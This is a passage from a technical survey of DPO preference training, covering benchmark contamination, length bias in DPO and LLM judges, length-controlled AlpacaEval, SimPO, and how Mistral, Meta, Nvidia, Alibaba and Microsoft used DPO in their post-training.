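Merging models made such a list hard to compile. Another user traced one chain of models back to Nectar, a second preference dataset that contained TruthfulQA questions. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO was trained on Nectar, the merged model Trinity-v1 included LeoScorpius, and Go-Bruins-v2.1.1 was based on Trinity-v1. A developer later in such a chain could have a contaminated model without using the dataset directly. In Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, one participant complained that people trained on TruthfulQA's answers, then announced they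 had matched GPT-4.

Meng and colleagues suggest that their TruthfulQA gains came from preference data that emphasized truthfulness. Their prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the gains may also have come from leaked TruthfulQA questions, unless they used a copy with those questions removed.

Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024. The best models had reached human baselines on several of them, and some fine-tuning sets contained material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The GSM8K setup also treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off many longer answers before they reached a result. The new tests were MMLU-Pro and GPQA for knowledge, MuSR for reasoning over long texts, the hardest problems from the MATH competition set, IFEval for following explicit instructions, and Big-Bench Hard. Scores now started from chance level, so a model that got half the questions right on a two-choice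 test would earn 0 instead of 50.

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking with 43.0, followed by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.7. Companies made all ten models in the first top ten, but this was not a fair test of hobbyists' merges because Hugging Face had begun with models picked by its staff and community. Abacus AI's Smaug-72B, trained with a DPO variant that penalizes drops in the chosen answer's probability, had been a leader on the old version and was also in the new top ten, so its strong results were not limited to the old tests.

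Even the new rankings depended on scoring details. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that in February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct math answers in unexpected formats. Some models moved more than 200 places.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

Long answers helped models on AlpacaEval but could hurt them on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face noticed that some chat models did worse on the Open LLM Leaderboard's MATH test than the models they were based on, apparently because they had become too wordy.

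One reason is the model used as the judge. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 compared answers from 13-billion-parameter models with answers from an older OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in their answers. Some of this correlation may reflect quality, since a fuller answer can be better.

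The same preference enters the training data when GPT-4 labels the pairs. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* explains that the chosen answers in popular datasets mostly come from OpenAI models or resemble their style, while many rejected ones come from weaker open models. DPO then teaches the model these differences, including differences in length that have nothing to do with quality. People also favor longer answers, but less strongly. In Anthropic's dialogue dataset, chosen answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summary dataset, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2.

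The DPO loss can amplify the difference because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token of the chosen answer 1 percent more likely, the log-probability rises by about 1 for a 100-token answer and by about 3 for a 300-token answer. The same change per token widens the margin more when the chosen answer is longer, so longer answers receive a larger gradient. Training also pushes long rejected answers down harder. Summing therefore strengthens whatever length bias the pairs contain, and in most preference datasets the chosen answers are longer.

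*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimization is sensitive to answer length. It proposes a version of the loss that separates the effect of extra length from the rest of the likelihood, and reports 10 to 40 percent shorter answers and better performance.

### Park's measurements and the length penalty

Park and colleagues measured the effect by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on the dialogue and summary datasets at three values of β and sampling 256 answers from each model. The DPO models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longer at smaller values of β. In the two datasets, the chosen answers were only 5 and 8 percent longer than the rejected ones, so the models had lengthened their answers far more than they would have by imitating the pairs.

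The implied reward helps explain this. It had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of its variation on answers the trained model wrote itself. DPO can therefore over-optimize as RLHF does, a possibility Rafailov and colleagues had left open.

The proposed repair subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward before deriving the loss. If |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, the result is

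$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\right)\right]$$

The extra terms make the model learn more from pairs in which the chosen answer is the shorter one. If α is 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of the usual 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

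The penalty shortened answers considerably. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reported win rates were close to 20 percent better on dialogue and 15 percent better on summaries than those of ordinary DPO models that kept their answers short through a larger β. Compared with ordinary DPO at the same β, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. The penalty thus removed much of the extra length with little effect on the win rate, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers.

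One run also suggests why DPO often seems to finish learning early. On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. After that, only answer length and KL divergence from the reference model kept increasing. The length-penalized model improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers about half as long and less than 40 percent of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues tested only one model size, so their results don't show how the effect changes with scale.

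*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) later combined the length penalty with protections against mislabelled pairs and over-optimization.

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

By early 2024, AlpacaEval was using GPT-4 Turbo both as the judge and as the model to beat. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected the scores after the fact by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

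$$P(m\text{ beats }b)=\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline, and the θ terms are their general quality. The lengths of their answers are ℓ_m and ℓ_b, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's decisions about this model. Because tanh levels off, an extremely long answer gains little over a very long one. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty, where γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x and the ψ terms are each model's sensitivity to it.

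The corrected score is the average win probability over the 805 prompts with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model's quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.5, φ is 1, and its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.76, which gives the model a 57 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 38 percent.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell shows the win rates for the concise, standard and detailed prompts, in that order.

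| | Raw win rate, percent | Length-controlled, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3 |

On the raw metric, one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points, and a wordy Claude 2.1 scored higher than a concise GPT-4 Turbo. The length correction reduced GPT-4 Turbo's range to about 10 points. Claude 2.1's range was still 12 points, so either the correction was incomplete or the extra detail improved some answers.

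The leaderboard itself changed too. Lengths are in characters.

| | Length | Raw, percent | Length-controlled, percent | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Snorkel AI's Mistral 7B with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual AI's Mistral 7B with KTO | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

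KTO is a direct preference method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer, rather than a pair of answers to compare. On the raw metric, both fine-tunes of a 7-billion-parameter model beat Claude 3 Opus and more than doubled the score of the June 2023 GPT-4. *How RLHF works, part 2* named both as examples of scores too good to be true. After correcting for length, they were still level with that GPT-4, so length was probably not the only reason for their high scores.

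Dubois and colleagues also compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is moderate (p = 0.07). A high correlation across models of very different strength doesn't show that the metric can order two similar fine-tunes correctly.

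### SimPO and the average log-probability

SimPO, the loss proposed by Meng and colleagues, replaces DPO's implied reward with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The constant γ is a target for how far ahead the chosen answer should be. Dividing by length matters more here than in DPO because there is no reference probability to offset the sum. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, a 100-token answer totals −50 and a 200-token answer totals −100. Training on totals would have to close that gap of 50 to put the longer answer ahead, whereas both averages start at −0.5.

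Meng and colleagues also argue that training should directly optimize the average log-probability because it is close to what guides a model when it generates text. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one in almost half of the pairs that DPO's implied reward ranked correctly.

They compared the two losses on the same four starting models, with the same pairs for both losses in each setup:

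| DPO → SimPO | Raw, percent | Length-controlled, percent | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 12.5 → 20.8 | 15.1 → 21.5 | 1,477 → 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.9 → 34.8 | 26.8 → 32.1 | 1,808 → 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 15.5 → 20.3 | 18.2 → 22.0 | 1,585 → 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 37.9 → 40.5 | 40.3 → 44.7 | 1,883 → 1,825 |

SimPO's answers were 13 to 26 percent longer than DPO's in three of the four setups. Correcting for length reduced SimPO's lead in those three, in one case from 9.9 points to 5.3. SimPO still led by about 4 to 6 points in every setup, so length alone can't explain the gains.

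Meng and colleagues cite SimPO's higher scores after length correction as evidence that it barely exploits length. But the corrected score was not higher for Mistral 7B Instruct. A rise after correction also mainly reflects answers shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, which averaged 2,049 characters, and a model can stay below that average while still writing longer answers than its DPO counterpart.

Removing length normalization from SimPO cut the corrected win rate from 21.5 to 11.9 percent for the first model and from 32.1 to 19.1 percent for the second, and led to long, repetitive text. Adding it to DPO raised the corrected win rate from 15.1 to 21.0 percent for the first model, whose preference pairs had a strong length bias, but lowered it from 26.8 to 21.7 percent for the second, whose chosen and rejected answers were similar in length. This supports the view that the length problem comes largely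 from the preference pairs. Liquid AI later used length-normalized DPO for its LFM2 models.

SimPO's lead over DPO may also come partly from tuning. Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for both methods, but they searched 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO. When Ahrabian and colleagues tuned both methods more widely on Phi-3 Medium, a reward model rated the best SimPO model's answers higher than the best DPO model's only 51 percent of the time. SimPO's answers were 23 percent shorter than DPO's, and those from length-normalized DPO were 16 percent shorter.

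Better preference labels raised the length-corrected win rate more than switching from DPO to SimPO did. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's corrected win rate rose from 40.3 to 48.2 percent. SimPO reached 53.7 percent with the same labels, but without the length correction both methods scored 47.5 percent.

A model with a high chat score could also get worse on other benchmarks. After users complained about that SimPO model, its developers found that its score had fallen from 78.5 to 57.4 percent on GSM8K and from 61.7 to 54.9 percent on MMLU. Halving the learning rate nearly eliminated these losses but lowered the corrected AlpacaEval score to 44.6 percent. A SimPO version of Google's Gemma 2 9B avoided this trade-off and reached 72.4 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.0 percent for a version of GPT-4 Turbo.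 In September 2024, Chatbot Arena's voters ranked it 25th, 11 places above the original Gemma model and first among models under 10 billion parameters. This was a real improvement, but a far smaller one than the AlpacaEval score implied.

### Formatting, style and customized models

The correction adjusts only for length. Dubois and colleagues note that judges also favour answers containing lists and answers from models similar to themselves, and that the same regression could include other features.

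Chatbot Arena's operators added a similar option, called style control, in August 2024. Arena scores come from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to people's votes. Style control adds terms for the difference between two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists, then scores the models as if those differences were zero. Of these features, length had by far the largest effect. With style control on, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

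Neither correction distinguishes padding from useful detail. According to *How RLHF works, part 2*, the PPO-trained model Starling Beta climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena while its answers grew longer in a way that helped users. Someone who wants thorough explanations may learn more from the uncorrected ranking. Tone is harder to measure than the number of headings, and the same post attributes some of Llama 3's success on the Arena to a more entertaining personality.

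In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena that it had customized to appeal to human voters. The Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made the customization clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, added the public version to the Arena and tightened their rules.

### What a rank could say about DPO

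A model's rank depends on its base model, data, answer length and training method, and the training method was often not the largest factor. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the four starting models in the SimPO experiments scored between 6.2 and 26.0 percent before Meng and colleagues trained them further. Relabelling the preference pairs added 8 points for DPO, and replacing DPO with SimPO added 4 to 6.

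Nine of the top ten models used DPO, which shows that models trained with it could rank highly. We can't conclude that DPO caused their rank without also knowing how many of the thousands of lower-ranked models used it. Many probably did, since DPO took little compute and was popular. The SimPO experiments are better evidence about the loss function, but Meng and colleagues left PPO to future work.

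In March 2025, burtenshaw announced the Open LLM Leaderboard's retirement on Hugging Face and recommended Chatbot Arena as the first place to look instead. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the Open LLM Leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated more than 11,000 models. Chatbot Arena continued and became a company in 2025. AlpacaEval's code and prompts are public, so developers with access to a judge model can run the test themselves.

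## What developers disclosed about adopting DPO

In November 2023, Lambert had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with DPO. He wrote in Interconnects that many experts he had talked to saw a fundamental conflict between DPO's mathematics and the realities of RLHF at scale. Over the next 13 months, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Meta published models whose training included a DPO stage.

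These companies wrote far more about how they made their preference pairs than about what else they had tried. In January 2024, DeepSeek reported using SFT and then DPO for the chat versions of DeepSeek LLM. The table covers the other companies.

| Model | Optimizer after SFT | Source of the pairs | Rounds | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (Mistral AI, December 2023) | DPO | Not stated | Not stated | Careful instruction following |
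| Phi-3 (Microsoft, April 2024) | DPO | Unwanted outputs as rejected answers; public and in-house safety data | Not stated | Steering the model away from unwanted behavior |
| Nemotron-4 340B (Nvidia, June 2024) | DPO, then a variant called RPO | Answers from several intermediate models, ranked by checkers, a judge model or a reward model | 1 of DPO, 3 of RPO | Not stated for DPO; RPO uses the size of the quality gap |
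| Qwen2 (Alibaba, July 2024) | DPO, offline and then online | Answers from Qwen models, ranked by people or programs; later the current policy's answers, ranked by a reward model | 1 offline; online not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 3 (Meta, July 2024) | DPO with a likelihood term | Answers from recent Llama 3 models, ranked by people | 6 | Simpler, more stable and easier to scale than reinforcement learning |
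| Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024) | DPO | Single tokens that change the chance of success; then whole answers, ranked by GPT-4o | 2 | Matching human preferences and avoiding unwanted behavior |

Only Meta explained why it preferred DPO to reinforcement learning. Mistral AI and Microsoft described what they wanted from preference training, but PPO could have served the same purposes.

### Mixtral and the first commercial endpoints

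Lambert's observation was out of date within weeks. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, on 11 December. The release post, *Mixtral of experts* (2023), reports that the instruction-following version was trained with SFT and DPO. On the same day, the company opened beta access to a commercial service with three chat endpoints, one of which ran this version. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) lists DPO among the alignment techniques used for the service.

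Mistral AI disclosed little else. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the technical paper, covers the training in one sentence, which mentions "a paired feedback dataset". The paper doesn't give the dataset's size or origin, or the training settings.

Mixtral Instruct scored 8.30 on MT-Bench, about the same as GPT-3.5. On 22 December, its Chatbot Arena rating was 1121, compared with 1117 for Claude 2.1, 1110 for the largest Tülu 2 model and 1077 for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Those ratings imply that it would win about 56 percent of comparisons with Llama 2 Chat and 50.6 percent with Claude 2.1, a negligible lead. Arena ratings come from human votes, so they don't depend on GPT-4's judgments as MT-Bench scores do. But Mistral AI published no scores from before the DPO stage, and Mixtral also had a stronger base model than Llama 2 Chat, so it's impossible to tell from the ratings how much DPO contributed.

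### Llama 3's six rounds

Meta gave the most detailed account in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that it released that July. Meta already knew how to run PPO. As Lambert and Timbers outline, Llama 2 had gone through several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. For Llama 3, Meta kept the rounds and replaced PPO with DPO. Each of the six rounds had five steps:

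1. Annotators held conversations with the latest models. At each turn, they compared answers from two different models and rated the better one as marginally, slightly, clearly or significantly better. They could also edit it, which produced a third answer that ranked above the other two.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar answers.
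3. The best available chat model wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. This is rejection sampling.
4. Meta ran SFT on the selected answers, together with synthetic data and a small amount of human-written data. This took 8,500 to 9,000 updates for the largest models.
5. Meta trained the SFT model with DPO on the newest preference pairs.

The resulting models generated answers for the next round's annotators. At each of the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta also averaged the weights of models from runs with different data or settings.

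Llama 3 still used a reward model, but only to select the answers that the policy would imitate in SFT, not in the DPO loss. SFT started from the pretrained model in each round, so improvements carried over between rounds mainly through better data.

This procedure was closer to semi-online training than Zephyr's was, because Zephyr learned from a fixed file of other models' answers. If the Llama 3 model from one round began to answer $1.56 to the pencil question, annotators could reject that answer in the next round, and the new pair would go into the DPO data. In Lanchantin and colleagues' terms, Llama 3's refresh interval was one round and Zephyr's was infinite.

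Meta trained its reward model on all its comparisons but used only the latest batches for DPO, explaining that recent answers were closer to what the current policy would write. Old comparisons remain useful for training a reward model, which has to judge good and bad answers of many kinds, but they are less useful for DPO because they can involve mistakes the policy no longer makes.

The procedure was still not strictly semi-online, because the pairs stayed fixed within each round, the two answers in a pair came from different models, and the policy that learned from them was a newly trained SFT model. Human annotation also limited how often Meta could refresh the data.

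### Meta's settings and changes to the loss

Meta set β to 0.1, as Hugging Face had for Zephyr, but its learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ was 20 times Zephyr's and the same as Meta's own SFT rate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO needs an unusually low learning rate. Fresher pairs, fewer updates or the changes to the loss may have made larger steps safe. Meta says its DPO stage had fewer updates than SFT, but does not give the number or the batch size. For a model of similar size, Nvidia searched learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻⁷ and β values between 0.0003 and 0.003, so the top of each range was about 33 times lower than Meta's value.

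Meta made two changes to the DPO loss. The first excluded special formatting tokens, such as the ones that open a message or end an answer. When these tokens counted toward the loss, models sometimes repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

Meta's suggested explanation is based on the DPO loss. Both answers in a pair finish with the same end token. DPO raises that token's probability after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, even though both answers may have stopped in the right place. Because both updates change the same weights, they can disrupt the model's general ability to stop at the right point. Masking the token preserves the stopping behavior the model learned during SFT.

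The second change was a likelihood term on the chosen answer, weighted at 0.2, to preserve formatting and counter likelihood displacement. Its strength depends on whether Meta summed or averaged the tokens' log-probabilities, which Meta did not disclose. In the earlier example of policies A and B, a summed term would add 1.4 more to policy B's loss than to policy A's. An average over 284 tokens, the mean answer length in Meta's preference data, would add only 0.005 more.

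Meta also trained only on pairs where annotators had rated the chosen answer "better" or "significantly better". This removed many near-ties, where the DPO loss would have lowered the probability of an answer almost as good as the chosen one.

Llama 3 could handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but Meta used only short inputs in its DPO data. This did not hurt performance on long inputs as long as the SFT model handled them well. Meta attributes this to the small number of DPO updates.

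### Meta's comparison with PPO

Meta also tried PPO and other on-policy algorithms, but reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better", especially on tests such as IFEval, whose instructions a program can check.

The claim about compute is plausible. With the byte counts used earlier for 7-billion-parameter models, DPO with a 405-billion-parameter policy and reference model would take 7,290 GB before activations, while PPO would take 14,580 GB if its value and reward models were the same size. Smaller value and reward models would reduce the difference, but PPO would still have to generate answers with the 405-billion-parameter policy during training.

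Meta's procedure also required a lot of generation, since rejection sampling needed 10 to 30 answers per prompt in every round. With DPO, Meta could generate these answers outside the training loop and reuse them. Meta adopted memory-management software that more than doubled the speed of this step, which suggests that the compute it required mattered. Meta didn't publish the total compute for the six rounds or an estimate for an equivalent procedure with PPO.

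The claim about performance is harder to assess because Meta published no scores for its PPO models and didn't specify their size, which reward they used or how much tuning they received. The reward matters a lot for IFEval, since a learned reward model may fail to penalize a missing paragraph that a simple program would detect. PPO might have done better with such a program as its reward. The final 405-billion-parameter model scored 88.6 on IFEval, compared with 88.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 85.6 for GPT-4o. The whole recipe therefore taught instruction following well, but the SFT data may account for much of this. Nvidia and Microsoft both measured IFEval before and after their first DPO stage, and neither found a clear improvement.

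Still, Meta's account is more credible than similar claims from DPO's developers, because the company had experience with PPO, plenty of hardware and no method of its own to promote. The account is good evidence that DPO was the better choice for Meta's team, data and tools in 2024, but only weak evidence of how the two algorithms compare when tuned equally well.

### Nemotron-4 and the size of the quality gap

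Nvidia was more open about DPO's problems. More than 98 percent of the SFT and preference data for Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. Several intermediate models answered each prompt, and Nvidia used a known answer or a checking program to determine which answers were right when one was available. Otherwise, a judge model compared the answers in early versions of the data, and a reward model scored them in later versions. Nvidia switched because the reward model was right on 87 percent of a set of hard comparisons, while the judge model was right on only 54 percent.

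According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), both chosen and rejected answers became steadily less likely during DPO, even when the chosen answers were good. Long training led to overfitting, and gains on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with losses on another, such as MMLU. Nvidia added a small likelihood term to the loss and kept only 160,000 pairs with high-quality chosen answers. It considered the term especially useful because the pairs came from models other than the reference model.

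Nvidia also objected that DPO ignores how much better the chosen answer is. If a reward model scores one answer at 4.0 and the other at 3.5, DPO pushes them apart just as it would if the second had scored 0, so the model unlearns a good answer. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO) uses the reward model's scores to set a target for each pair. If m is the DPO margin multiplied by β, and d is the difference between the two rewards, the version Nvidia used has the loss

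$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(d)\log\frac{\sigma(d)}{\sigma(m)}+(1-\sigma(d))\log\frac{1-\sigma(d)}{1-\sigma(m)}\right]$$

This is the KL divergence between the reward model's and the policy's predictions of which answer will win. It reaches zero when m equals d. A reward difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 percent chance of winning, and once the policy's implied reward difference matches it, the pair stops changing the policy. A difference of 4 corresponds to 98 percent. As d grows without limit, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss. IPO also sets a finite target for the margin, but it uses the same target for every pair.

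Nvidia ran one round of DPO, then three of RPO. Each RPO round started from the previous round's model and used that model as its reference.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After 1 round of RPO | After 3 rounds of RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval, percent of prompts | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

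DPO barely changed the scores, while the first round of RPO raised IFEval by 16.5 points. But RPO also used 300,000 pairs instead of 160,000, with looser filtering, so the new loss may not be the main reason for the gain. Nvidia didn't report another round of DPO on the larger dataset, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the data.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) later compared repeated rounds of DPO and RPO. With an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO's win rates on three measures rose from 68–69 percent after one round to 83–85 percent after three. A version of RPO was 7 to 11 points ahead of DPO after the same number of rounds. The choice of loss and the extra rounds both seem to help, although later rounds also used new prompts.

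### Qwen2's online DPO stage

Alibaba went further than Meta toward online training. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes an offline DPO stage on a prepared dataset, followed by an online stage. In the online stage, the current model generated several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst to form a new preference pair. Because people didn't have to label these pairs, Alibaba could refresh them much more often than Meta could. Alibaba didn't report how often it did so or how much the online stage improved the models.

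Programs labelled some of the prepared pairs. For mathematics, Alibaba paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that didn't. For programming, it ran the code against tests. For instructions with constraints, such as a length limit, a model wrote a Python function to check the answer. Alibaba and Nvidia were using program-checked answers for DPO some months before Tülu 3 gave RLVR its name.

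Alibaba also tried to limit the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities during preference training. It used an optimizer that blends the policy with the SFT model throughout training instead of averaging the two once at the end. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reported that, in experiments on UltraFeedback with models of up to 8 billion parameters, one version of this optimizer improved chat scores and average benchmark results more than any alternative. Merging at the end brought little benefit in most cases and lowered the chat scores.

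### Phi-3, Phi-4 and pivotal tokens

Microsoft used DPO on much smaller models, the Phi-3 family, which ranged from 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one SFT stage and one DPO stage, with data on chat format, reasoning and safety. Microsoft used unwanted outputs as the rejected answers, which lets developers directly correct faults they find. A separate team at the company tried to provoke harmful replies, and the developers created more training data in response. Harmful replies became much less common, but Microsoft compared the model only before and after all its safety training, so DPO's share of the improvement is unknown.

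The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 had two rounds of DPO. The first used a new kind of pair, in which each answer was a single token. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) argues that a few "pivotal" tokens often decide whether a long solution succeeds. In one example, GPT-4o solved a competition problem despite generating a token that made success much less likely. It had given that token a probability of only 0.12. If this solution were the chosen answer in an ordinary pair, DPO would strongly reinforce the risky token because the solution happened to succeed.

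Pivotal token search finds such tokens by experiment:

1. The model completes a partial solution many times, and a program checks the results. The share of correct ones estimates the chance of success from that point.
2. The search compares this chance at the start and end of a stretch of text. If it changes by more than a set threshold, the search splits the stretch and repeats the test on each part, down to single tokens.
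3. For each pivotal token, the question and the solution up to that point become the prompt. A token that raises the chance of success becomes the chosen answer, and one that lowers it becomes the rejected answer.

Suppose a solution to the pencil question begins "Twelve pencils make". If the next token is "four", the model will probably continue with "groups of three" and reach $1.60. If it is "12", the model may multiply 12 by 40 cents. The pair then contains only "four" and "12", so the loss doesn't depend on length or on the wording of the rest of the solution.

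The change in the chance of success is also an estimate of the token's advantage, which PPO gets from its value model. Microsoft replaced that learned estimate with repeated sampling, which requires generating many responses and works only where a program can check the result. Microsoft skipped questions that the model answered correctly less than 20 percent or more than 80 percent of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare in its answers to them. Likelihood displacement can still occur with single-token pairs, which the "No" and "Never" experiment also used.

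The first round used about 250,000 pairs, nearly all of them from the search. The second used about 850,000 pairs of full-length answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself, which GPT-4o scored for accuracy, style and detail. Microsoft also tested the second round without the first:

| | SFT | Pivotal-token DPO only | Full-answer DPO only | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
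| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| ArenaHard (chat, judged by GPT-4) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

This is unusually informative for a company report, because it shows the effect of each round on the same starting model. Microsoft concludes that pivotal tokens helped most with reasoning and full answers helped most with ArenaHard. The MATH scores support the claim about reasoning, since pivotal tokens added 3.4 points and full answers only 0.5. The GPQA scores hardly support it, because the two kinds of pairs differed by 1.2 points and, with only 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The ArenaHard gain from full answers has the same weakness as Zephyr's chat scores, because GPT-4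 models were the judges in both training and the test.

DROP scores fell sharply with full answers. Microsoft believes the scoring software misrepresents the model's ability on this test, but it accepts the low IFEval score as a real weakness. It attributes this weakness to training data that focused on questions and reasoning, and expects more data on following instructions would fix it.

Both rounds also included pairs meant to stop the model from inventing facts. Microsoft had Phi-4 answer trivia questions several times to measure how often it was right. Microsoft then ranked a correct answer above a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal above a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. The pairs included only the first five tokens of each answer. The finished model declined many more questions about obscure facts, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of such facts, fell from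 3.7 to 3.0 because the scoring formula can penalize a model for declining questions it might have guessed correctly.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed

The companies with the best-known assistants published much less about their post-training. OpenAI, which had been open about InstructGPT's training, reported in March 2023 that it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, but withheld the model's size, its data and most details of its training. Google mentioned SFT, a reward model and RLHF in its December 2023 report on Gemini, and it also used RLHF for its open Gemma models. In March 2024 Anthropic described training Claude 3 with human feedback and with Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide reinforcement learning.

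These descriptions suggest that all three companies kept reinforcement learning, and Lambert and Timbers likewise summarize the closed recipes of 2024 as many stages of RLHF. The descriptions don't rule out a DPO stage, since companies use the term "RLHF" loosely. Alibaba's account of Qwen2, for example, puts both DPO stages under the heading of RLHF.

The public record also overrepresents successful uses of DPO, because a company that tries the method and drops it has little reason to write about it. Lambert knew of one company that had done this, but he didn't name it or explain what had gone wrong.

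OpenAI later let customers fine-tune its models with DPO. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used this service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs for three epochs. The service shows that OpenAI considered DPO useful for small, specialized datasets, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI used DPO for its own models.

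## Controlled comparisons of DPO and PPO on the same preference data

Meta tried both DPO and PPO for Llama 3 and chose DPO, but it published no scores from the comparison. Two research groups published their comparisons in 2024, and PPO scored higher in both. It led by a wide margin in competitive programming but by an average of less than one point on a broad set of tests, where the choice of preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

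### Competitive programming

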